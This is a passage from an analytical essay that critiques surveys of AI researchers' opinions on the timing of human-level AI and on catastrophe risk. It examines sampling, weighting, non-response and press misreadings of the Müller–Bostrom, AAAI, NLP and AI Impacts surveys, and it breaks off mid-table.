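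The groups disagreed much more about what would happen after HLMI. The median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years, compared with 50% to 60% in the other groups. AGI attendees also gave more probability to extreme outcomes of both kinds, with 28% for "extremely good" and 24% for "extremely bad", a total of 52% compared with 28% among the TOP100 respondents. They seem to have expected HLMI to change the world more, for better or worse, so it would be misleading to call them pessimists. This expectation fits their belief that superintelligence would soon follow.

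The AGI and TOP100 groups differed on how HLMI might come about as well as on risk. In the AGI group, 46% of respondents picked whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain in software) as one of the most promising approaches, while none of the 29 TOP100 respondents did. If 10% of the most cited authors had held that view, the chance of this result would have been 0.9^29, or about 5%, so the idea probably had little support among them. The groups did not differ significantly on any other approach. Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, so support for emulation probably does not explain the AGI group's earlier median.

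### How pooling shaped the headline

AGI attendees were 20% of the people invited (111 of 549) but gave 42% of the responses (72 of 170). The Greek association's share fell from 46% of the invitations to 15% of the responses.

The pooled median date is 2040, the same as the AGI group's. A pooled median normally lies between the lowest and highest group medians, so without the AGI attendees it would have been about 2048 to 2050. The median of the full pool is at the very bottom of its possible range, probably because many people in all the groups chose 2040 as a round number. Müller and Bostrom's abstract more cautiously gives a range of 2040 to 2050. The AI Impacts summary hides the difference between the groups by listing the TOP100 median as 2040 instead of the paper's 2050.

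Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 responses came from leading AI experts and that AGI researchers might be predisposed to expect HLMI early. Walsh put the same definition of HLMI to 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and several hundred readers of a news article about AI. Their median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 2061, 2065 and 2039 respectively. Walsh pointed out that the 2012–2013 survey's pooled median of 2040 was closest to the non-experts' median.

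But the AGI attendees can't be the whole explanation, because even the TOP100 and EETN medians were 11 years earlier than the median for Walsh's AI authors. Walsh's respondents first judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, and then chose from a short list of dates instead of naming any year. Either difference could have affected their answers.

Giving AGI attendees less weight would make the result more representative of AI researchers, but not necessarily more accurate. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power are now in the 2030s. Those forecasts use various definitions of AGI, but they are closer to the AGI group's estimate of 2040 than to the 2061 estimate from the AI authors Walsh surveyed.

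The effect of pooling on the risk question is easier to calculate, because the published figures are means. If group g has a mean of m_g and a weight of w_g, the pooled mean is:

pooled mean = Σ(w_g × m_g) / Σw_g

Weighting each group by its number of responses gives (43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) / 170, or 17%. The published figure is 18%, and the difference may arise because some people skipped the question. Other weights give quite different answers.

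| Weights | Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|
| Number of responses in each group | 17% |
| The same weight for every group | 14% |
| Number of people invited in each group | 12% |
| EETN and TOP100 only, by responses | 7% |
| PT-AI and AGI only, by responses | 22% |

None of these weightings is correct. That would require a defined target population and each group's share of it, and the survey had neither. Weighting by responses gives the most influence to whichever group was keenest to reply. Weighting by invitations makes 26 Greek researchers represent 250, so each of their answers counts about six times as much as an AGI attendee's. Equal weighting treats the four groups as equally important, although the organisers chose them partly for convenience. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to know what "the best experts" thought, which might justify using TOP100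 alone, but being cited often for work on topics such as logic or computer vision does not make someone an expert on the effects of superintelligence.

The same calculation changes the other well-known result. Müller and Bostrom summarised the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome as about one in three. The estimate was 20% for EETN and TOP100 together and 36% for the two conference groups.

The pool also contains duplicates, because several people belonged to more than one group and the organisers sent them a single questionnaire but counted their answers in each group. There were therefore fewer than 170 respondents, but the paper does not give the number of duplicates. Overlap with the Greek association is harder to trace because its members had no personal links to the questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom said they had put the raw data online, but the results page on the PT-AI website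 now only refers readers to the paper, so it is no longer easy to recalculate the pooled medians with each person counted once.

Writers who quoted the survey used the same data very differently. Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015) appears to have taken its headline from the pooled 18%, which is the average probability respondents gave to catastrophe, not the share of respondents who expected it. If every respondent had given catastrophe an 18% chance, the average would be 18% even though none of them expected one.

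Muehlhauser (2014), in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, reported only the TOP100 results, which gave average probabilities of 8% for existential catastrophe and 40% for "on balance good". Muehlhauser ran MIRI at the time and considered AI an eventual existential threat, so these milder numbers did not obviously help that case. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, cited the same 29 people's answers to show that concern was common among leading researchers. More than half had given at least a 15% chance to bad or extremely bad outcomes. The low average for catastrophe and the widespread concern are compatible, because TOP100 respondents thought most of the probability of a bad outcome lay in outcomes short of catastrophe.

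### "Theoretical" and "technical" groups

Müller and Bostrom pointed out that the groups they called "theoretical", PT-AI and AGI, answered the risk question differently from the groups they called "technical", EETN and TOP100. Later writers treated these as two camps. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI "or other very speculative fields" give about a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, and people in normal technical research give about 7%.

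The label "theoretical" suits the PT-AI participants, who mostly did not do technical work, but not the AGI group, the vast majority of whom did, according to Müller and Bostrom. The AGI participants differed from most AI researchers of the time because they aimed to build general intelligence rather than solve narrower problems.

The division doesn't hold on the other questions either. PT-AI's median date of 2048 is two years from the technical groups' medians and eight years from the AGI attendees'. Its 60% chance of superintelligence within 30 years is much closer to the technical groups' 50% and 55% than to the AGI group's 90%. The two conference groups gave similar answers only on the risk of catastrophe.

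Even there, the difference between theory and technical work is only one possible explanation. The people in PT-AI and AGI had all gone to a meeting, while the organisers found the others through an association and a citation ranking. The conference groups also knew who was asking, and they replied at much higher rates. Four groups are too few to show which of these differences mattered. The event itself may also have influenced the AGI attendees, who answered about ten days after a meeting that included a conference on the risks of AGI. Talks can change minds, as the one at Harvard did in 2026. That can't explain PT-AI's 18%, because its members answered more than a year after their conference.

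PT-AI's result is also odd because many of its members were critical of claims that AI would progress easily, yet the group gave catastrophe more than twice the probability that the most cited authors did. One explanation is that respondents had to assume HLMI would exist, and a person can doubt that it is coming soon and still think it would be dangerous. Another is that the firmest sceptics in the group never answered the survey.

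### Dreyfus's refusal

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* and gave a keynote speech at the 2011 PT-AI conference, told Müller and Bostrom that he would not think of responding to their questionnaire. He called it "biased" and "a waste of time", and allowed them to publish his reply. He objected that any discussion of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI up to then.

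Reminders are unlikely to persuade someone who rejects a survey's premise to take part. In their letter, Müller and Bostrom tried to reach such people by asking recipients to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But they also said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and a researcher who thought the subject was nonsense may not have wanted to contribute.

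Some people who did take part had similar complaints. *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, published on the PT-AI conference website, includes their remarks but doesn't identify which group each person belonged to. Tom Ziemke thought the questions were mostly suited to people who "actually believe in the possibility of HLMI". Mark Bishop suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the sample came from a broad range of engineers and technologists working in AI. Sam Freed gave a first-hand example of self-selection when he wrote that he would not be in the field of human-like AI if he weren't strongly optimistic about it. The sample did include some sceptics, such as an anonymous commenter who thought AI would go nowhere worthwhile until researchers took Dreyfus's objections into account.

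The analysis also reduced the influence of sceptics who answered. Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. This hardly matters for a 50% chance of HLMI, where only seven people ticked "never", but 28 did so for a 90% chance. If the other 142 responses all gave a year, the published median of 2075 is the midpoint of those years in date order. Counting "never" as later than any date would move the median to about 60% of the way through that list.

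### The check on non-respondents

To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to answer. Three did so. The two from TOP100 gave an average date of about 2025 for a 50% chance of HLMI, 25 years before their group's median. The one from PT-AI gave a date nine years earlier than the group's mean but 55 years later than its median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that the replies did not support the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

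Three answers are too few to rule out that most non-respondents expected HLMI later than their group's median. If 70% of them did, the chance that at least two out of three random replies would be earlier is still 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%.

These three may also have differed from the 25 who still did not answer. Using reluctant respondents to stand in for non-respondents assumes that the harder it is to get an answer from someone, the more that person resembles those who never answer. Survey researchers call this idea the continuum of resistance. *Estimating non-response bias in a survey on alcohol consumption* (2003) tested it with three postal surveys and could neither confirm nor reject it. In *Revisiting the continuum of resistance model in the digital age*, a study of about 16,000 respondents to a Norwegian health survey, people who answered after two reminders reported much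 the same health as those who answered within a week. This is evidence against non-response bias only if late respondents resemble non-respondents.

The check also left out most of the people who had not responded. The Greek association accounted for 224 of the 379 missing responses, and the organisers could not follow them up because they did not know which members had answered. They left out the AGI attendees because that group appeared to be "already biased in the opposite direction", which concedes a possible bias in the source of 42% of their data. The paper reports a comparison with the people who had to be pressed only for dates, although the four surveyed groups differed far more on the risk of catastrophe.

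### What four small groups can show

The design is still much better than a poll of one group. All four groups answered the same questions within months of each other, so wording can't explain the differences between them, as it might for the earlier polls at AI meetings. Müller and Bostrom also published each group's results, so others can reweight them. Polling only the Oxford attendees would have given a 24% chance of catastrophe, while polling only the most cited authors would have given 8%, and readers wouldn't have known in either case how much the choice of group mattered.

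The survey's main weakness is its small sample, with only 55 responses from the two technical groups. If a single EETN respondent had answered 100% instead of 0% on the risk of catastrophe, that group's mean would have risen from 6% to about 10%. The ten-year gap between the AGI and TOP100 median dates could easily be due to chance in samples this small and varied.

The gap on catastrophe is probably too large to be due to chance. The paper gives no measure of spread for this question, but answers between 0 and 100 with a mean of m cannot have a standard deviation above √(m(100 − m)), which is about 26 points for the 55 technical responses and 41 for the other 115. The standard error of the difference is then at most about 5 points, so the 15-point gap has a 95% margin of error of at most about 10. This calculation treats the responses as independent random samples, which they were not, but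 it suggests that the respondents in the two pairs of groups did hold different views.

It is less certain whether the people who did not answer differed in the same way, but the TOP100 figures allow a rough test. The 29 respondents gave catastrophe an average probability of 8%. For all 100 authors to have averaged 18%, the published pooled figure, the 71 who did not respond would have had to average about 22%, close to the AGI attendees' average. If anything, one would expect nonrespondents to give lower probabilities than respondents, since people who consider the subject important have more reason to reply.

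## Surveys of professional associations: AAAI and the computational linguists

There is no register of AI researchers, but professional associations keep lists of their members. Widely quoted surveys have drawn respondents from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society based in Washington DC, and from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL is for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Surveyors can use a membership list to count the people they could invite, and the association may publish statistics to compare with their sample. But the association controls the list, which is why Müller and Bostrom could not send personal reminders to their Greek group.

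Members of an association also identify with its subject. In its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) says that before the rise of deep learning, many machine learning researchers avoided calling their work "artificial intelligence" and stressed its statistical side. Such people had less reason to join a society for AI. AAAI adds that the field went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and that they learned to avoid speculating about the future. If so, long-standing members may be more reluctant than newcomers to predict dramatic change, whatever they know about the technology.

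Members are not always older, though. In summer 2021, 53% of ACL's members were students. A survey of an association's most honoured members therefore reaches a very different group from a survey of its whole mailing list.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, set out to challenge the surveys that Bostrom had cited in *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows that March on Etzioni's behalf. AAAI chooses Fellows for significant and sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years, so the survey left out almost everyone who had entered AI during the deep learning boom of the previous few years.

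The survey's only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows answered, a response rate of 41%.

| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
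| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", a category that included 92.5% of the answers.

Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked about timing, not about a threat to humanity, and had treated a late date as a lack of concern. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned for years about the risks of advanced AI, had taken part in the poll and ticked "more than 25 years". Etzioni had therefore counted him as unconcerned. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that by the same logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if they are more than 25 years away.

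They also argued that the results were consistent with Müller and Bostrom's, and the dates support this. In Etzioni's poll, "more than 25 years" meant after 2041. The most cited authors in the earlier survey had given a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of HLMI, a lower threshold than superintelligence. Anyone who shared that view would have chosen "more than 25 years".

The format also hid much disagreement. Because each Fellow could tick only one box, one who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would probably have chosen the same answer as one who saw a 1% chance. A Fellow who expected it in 2045 would probably also have chosen the same answer as one who expected it in 2500. The answer most relevant to danger is "never", since people who think superintelligence is impossible have no reason to fear it. Only a quarter of respondents chose that, and even they may have worried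 about less capable systems.

Dafoe and Russell said that Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That would also have been an overstatement, because a Fellow who thought it likely but not certain would presumably have picked a date. In his published response, Etzioni maintained that the article had offered "unique data" on the subject and apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not address the missing question about risk.

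Non-response is a smaller problem for this poll than its question. If 20% of the 193 Fellows had expected superintelligence within 25 years, they would have had to reply at about a third of the rate of the others for only 7.5% of respondents to give that answer. But people who expect superintelligence soon are, if anything, more likely to answer a question about it. The poll is therefore decent evidence that few AAAI Fellows in 2016 thought superintelligence would probably arrive by 2041. It is not evidence about AAAI's members as a whole, although BioEdge, a bioethics news site, described the respondents that way.

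### AAAI's 2025 survey

AAAI later surveyed a wider group for a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, including both Etzioni and Russell. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics. Its chair, outgoing AAAI president Francesca Rossi, wanted to include "the opinion of the entire AAAI community". AAAI's office staff prepared and sent the survey, and 475 people responded.

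The report gives neither a response rate nor the number of people who received the survey. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the survey as one of AAAI's members, but the report refers only to a "community", which could include people who attend AAAI's conferences without joining. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About 20% were students. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. AAAI does not compare these figures with its membership, so readers can't tell whether some groups, such as North Americans, were unusually willing to answer.

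The best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a judgement on large language models, but the question covered all current approaches. The paraphrase is defensible, since someone who doubts that any current approach will scale to AGI presumably doubts it of language models too. However, "dead end" misrepresents the result, because a method that is insufficient alone can still be an essential part of an approach that works. Live Science also called the respondents "industry experts", although two-thirds were academics.

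The results are less solid than the figure of 475 respondents suggests, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Only a little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which deals with robots and other systems that act in the physical world. AAAI warns that the embodied AI group was self-selected. The same caution applies to a finding about symbolic AI, the older approach that uses explicit rules and logic. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% of "researchers" believe a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. The figure in AAAI's report is 61.8% of those who answered the reasoning questions, which is about 160 people, or a third of all respondents. Most people who answered those questions said reasoning was relevant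 to their own research, and they may have been more sympathetic to symbolic methods than those who skipped them.

About 160 people seem to have answered the ethics and safety questions. AAAI does not give the number, but the percentages it reports fit 160, since 58.75% is exactly 94 out of 160 and 49.38% is 79 out of 160 after rounding. This sample was not random, and even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of up to about 8 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for 475.

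Those respondents considered misinformation (75%), privacy (58.75%) and responsibility (49.38%) among the most pressing ethical challenges. Just over half thought that people working on short-term ethical problems should coordinate better with those working on long-term risks. The published results include no estimate of the chance of extinction and no date for AGI. They show that many of AAAI's members worry about harms that already exist, but not that its community considers extinction unlikely.

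The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing AGI research until safety mechanisms were in place, while 82% thought that AGI developed by private companies should be under public control. Opposition to a pause is a poor measure of how dangerous people think AGI would be, because a researcher might consider it very dangerous and still oppose a pause as unenforceable. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) mentions this objection in its account of the survey. Since 82% favored public control, many opponents of a pause probably did not want to leave AGI to the companies building it.

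AI has become much more capable since these people answered, and some researchers now think AGI has arrived. They include four San Diego academics from philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, who argued this in a *Nature* comment article that Johnson describes for the University of California. In a Turing test at the same university in March 2025, the month AAAI published its report, people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be.

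If the four academics are right, the sceptical majority was proved wrong very quickly. On a stricter definition, such as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, AGI has not arrived. The forecast is also hard to score because it refers to "scaling up current AI approaches". Developers have changed how they train models as well as making them larger, so if AGI results from both, each side could claim to have been right. The 76% still measures how sceptical this group was during a period of rapid progress.

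### The computational linguists

The survey of computational linguists had a clearer target population. In May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed opinion on disputes within the field. It defined an active NLP researcher as anyone with at least two papers in ACL venues in the previous three years, whether or not they belonged to the association. The ACL's archive of papers showed that 6,323 people qualified.

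The team advertised the survey instead of inviting a random sample of the 6,323. It sent a call for participation to ACL's mailing list, handed out flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin, posted on Twitter, WeChat and Slack, and wrote personally to 568 prolific authors to attract more senior people. It also promised to give $10 to charity for each respondent. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 reported enough papers to qualify. The results are based on those 327, about 5% of the target population. That percentage isn't a response rate in the usual sense, because nobody knows how many of the 6,323 saw an invitation.

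Michael and colleagues looked for bias by comparing respondents with ACL's own statistics.

| Characteristic | Respondents | ACL statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the United States | 58% | 35% |
| Lives in Asia or the Pacific | 8% | 26% |
| Man | 67% | 70% |
| Student | 35% | 53% |

The figures for men come from attendance at a 2017 conference and the others from membership in 2021. Neither group is the same as recently published authors, so the comparison is rough. For example, many student members may not yet have published two papers, which would explain some of the last gap. But the shortage of people from Asia is large enough to matter even in a rough comparison. The team blamed its own recruitment methods, particularly Twitter, where 37% of respondents had heard about the survey.

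The published percentages are not weighted to correct for this. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much weighting by country could matter. If agreement with some statement differs by d percentage points between respondents inside and outside the United States, reducing the American share from 58% to 35% changes the overall result by:

(0.58 − 0.35) × d = 0.23d

Even a 20-point difference would therefore move the result by less than 5 points. But weighting could not correct for a difference between Twitter users and other researchers in the same country. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter is probably a large source of bias, but argue that the results are still useful because much of the field's public debate happens there.

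In the question closest to existential risk, respondents judged whether AI systems' decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed. The survey had no neutral option, and the percentage excludes people who called the question ill-posed, said they knew too little, or declined to answer.

"Plausible" is vague. One person might call a 1% chance plausible and another might require 20%, so the 36% can't be converted into a probability or compared directly with the 2023 median of 5% among AI authors. The event is also broader than extinction, because a nuclear war might leave many survivors. It is narrower in another respect, because someone worried about terrorists using AI to design a weapon might not count that as a decision made by AI.

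On another question, 87% agreed that NLP research would have a good net effect on the world in future. If roughly the same people answered this question and the one about catastrophe, at least 23% (36 + 87 − 100) must have agreed with both statements. So most of the 36% who considered a catastrophe plausible still expected their field to do more good than harm.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

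Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of the target population would agree with each statement. Respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the team averaged the midpoints.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring fields | 53% | 82% |
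| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| Linguistics or cognitive science will inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 | 42% | 61% |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% |

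Respondents were good at guessing their peers' views on the importance of AGI and the risk of catastrophe, but they thought belief in scaling was almost three times as common as the survey found. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling may not have reflected what most of the field believed.

Some of these errors could come from uncertainty. If people choose one of the five ranges at random, their guesses will average 50%, so a group with little idea of the answer will underestimate popular views and overestimate unpopular ones. That might account for much of the gap on scaling, where the average guess was close to 50%. It can't explain the result on linguistics and cognitive science, where the average guess was below 50% and the real figure was above it. In that case, researchers seem to have been wrong about their colleagues' views.

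The team could compare guesses only with the answers of the 327 people who responded, and a guess that was wrong about them might have been right about all 6,323 people in the target population. But for 47% of that population to believe in scaling, believers would have had to respond at less than a quarter of the rate of everyone else. That is hard to believe of a survey that recruited so heavily on Twitter, so non-response probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

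These results are a reason to be careful when a prominent researcher describes what "most people in the field" think about AI. Even active members of one small community misjudged each other's views on several questions they had all just spent time thinking about.

### Comparing the three surveys

| | AAAI Fellows, 2016 | AAAI community, 2025 | Computational linguists, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counted | 193 senior researchers | Not defined | Authors of at least two recent ACL papers |
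| Answers | 80 (41%) | 475, but fewer on each topic | 327 (about 5% of 6,323) |
| Relevant question | When superintelligence will arrive | Whether to pause research until safety mechanisms exist | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war |
| Result | 92.5% said in more than 25 years or never | 70% opposed a pause | 36% agreed |

Etzioni's poll had by far the highest response rate, but its single question had little to do with the conclusion he drew from it. The survey of computational linguists reached only a small share of its target population, yet readers can learn more about risk from it, because it asked about catastrophe directly and the team published enough information to judge who was missing. The team also put the results online in a form that lets readers compare answers across demographic groups. AAAI's 2025 survey is the hardest to assess,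 since nobody outside the association can calculate its response rate.

The three surveys can't show whether Fellows, AAAI's wider community and computational linguists disagree about risk, because they had no question in common. The closest overlap is on scaling, which most respondents doubted in both 2022 and 2025. But the computational linguists judged whether scaling could solve practically any important problem in NLP, while AAAI's respondents judged whether it would lead to AGI.

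Company researchers are probably underrepresented in the two larger surveys. They made up 19% of AAAI's respondents and 22% of the computational linguists, although AAAI observes that more and more AI researchers work in companies. Those who took part may not have been typical of company staff either, since 62% of the computational linguists in industry described their job as oriented towards publication.

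## Surveys of authors at the large machine-learning conferences

Most machine learning research appears at conferences, so their author lists are a good place to find researchers. AI Impacts has used such lists since 2016 for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), now the usual source for what AI researchers think about extinction. In every published round, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. That result is unlikely to be due to activists flooding the survey. The stronger claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk is less well supported, and a separate survey of a very similar group found a median of 2%.

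### How the 2023 round worked

Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading machine learning conferences. AAAI's conference and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) is the top journal in its field. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. The 2,778 people who answered at least one question were 15% of the remaining 18,459, or 14% if the failed addresses count as non-responses.

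AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) tested payment before offering it to everyone, by offering a reward to only one of two random groups of 1,003 people. The group offered the reward responded at a substantially higher rate, so everyone was then offered $50 or an equivalent donation for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. Money gives people a reason to answer that has little to do with their opinions about AI. The team also sent an advance notice and at least four reminders, all within about three weeks.

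The invitation did not mention risk, but it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about it. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI. AI Impacts reports that the response rate was 8–9% for every combination before further reminders. Grace cautions that this was not a careful experiment, but she would probably have noticed if MIRI's name had strongly attracted worried researchers.

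The survey had far more questions than one person could reasonably answer, so most questions were shown only to random subsets of respondents. Only 655 people answered the question about extinction within 100 years, because only about a quarter of respondents saw it. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey, so such low numbers don't mean that most people skipped the question, as some critics assumed. Completion was lower in the 2022 round, when 27% of the 738 respondents did not finish.

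### What respondents said about risk in 2023

Everyone saw a question about the long-run effects of HLMI, and almost everyone also answered one of three questions about extinction.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
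| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from any AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The question about losing control has the highest median, even though losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction. This is possible because different people answered each version. The same pattern had appeared a year earlier, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that it arose because the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The 2023 figures fit this explanation. People favour round numbers, so the median is 10% if slightly more than half of them answer 10% or higher, and it can fall to 5% if slightly fewer do. The actual shares were 51% and 47%, a gap that could well be chance in groups of this size.

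Of respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, although 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people whether concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet 70% of those asked about AI safety research wanted society to prioritize it more. Many researchers seem to think that other people worry for the wrong reasons but that the risk still deserves more work.

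The most widespread concerns were about more immediate risks. Of the 1,345 people who rated 11 scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

### Earlier rounds and the missing 2024 results

AI Impacts has kept almost all the questions the same, so the rounds are easier to compare with one another than with other surveys.

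| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Want AI safety research to have a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The 5% figure stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, but the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Over the same period the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, so expecting powerful AI sooner evidently did not make researchers as a group expect worse results from it.

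AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In July 2025, Grace told a forum user who had asked for newer surveys that the results would be out soon (AlexChalk, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). AI Impacts' methodology FAQ, which mentions that the 2023 paper had been published in a journal, still lists the 2024 results as coming.

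The newest ESPAI figures are therefore three years old, and opinion may have changed considerably since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of the ESPAI respondents who answered a question about the pace of progress said a slower pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Differences in wording and sampling may explain part of the gap.

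### From two venues to six

The 2022 round went to a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors, because another survey team was using the other half. The 2023 round added four venues and went to more than three times as many people. If the choice of venue had a large effect on the answers, authors from the added venues should have answered very differently from those at NeurIPS and ICML.

Adding venues to the 2023 survey made little difference to the forecast dates. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 1,895 (58%) had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 had not. Grace and colleagues compared answers from the original and added venues and found that the dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by about three months. The gap for the automation of all occupations was about six years, which is small for an event that respondents put 93 years away. The dates for individual tasks differed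 by well under a year, with two exceptions.

But the published comparison by venue covers only dates. Müller and Bostrom's four groups also gave similar dates for HLMI but disagreed widely about the danger, so agreement on timing is weak evidence of agreement on risk. On risk, AI Impacts notes that the median stayed at 5% when the number of venues grew. That comparison is less direct, because the year also changed and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell by ten points.

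If the new venues alone explained that fall, 48% of NeurIPS and ICML authors would still have given at least a 10% chance in 2023. Only about 24% of the other authors could then have done so, since the overall figure was 38% (0.58 × 48 + 0.42 × 24 ≈ 38). Such a twofold difference on risk would be surprising between two overlapping communities that agree so closely on dates. Opinion probably shifted somewhat in both, but an analysis of the risk answers by venue would be better evidence than this calculation.

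### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

The team compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to check which kinds of people were less likely to respond. The table shows how the two samples differed and how each kind of respondent answered.

| Group | Participation | Views of those who took part |
|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median extinction risk of 5%, the same as academics |
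| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invited person | 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 57.8% overall |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invited person | Median extinction risk of 10% among those with a first degree from Asia |

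Correcting for these differences would change the results little. Few industry researchers and highly cited authors responded, but those who did gave much the same answers as everyone else. Women made up about a tenth of each sample, so even a big difference in their views would hardly affect the overall figures. Including more people from Asia would, if anything, make the results more pessimistic.

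Seniority made slightly more difference to the answers than AI Impacts suggests when it says the effect was small. Among respondents who had worked in their current field for at least 20 years, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, about ten points below the overall share. The number of citations made no such difference. There may be too few respondents with 20 years' experience to affect the overall result much.

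### A probable error in the figures on people who had thought most

Researchers also said how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The published results for this question contradict each other. The shares below come from one table in the paper by Grace and colleagues, and the medians come from another table.

| | "Very little" or "a little" thought (621 people) | "A lot" or "a great deal" (1,113 people) |
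|---|---|---|
| Gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
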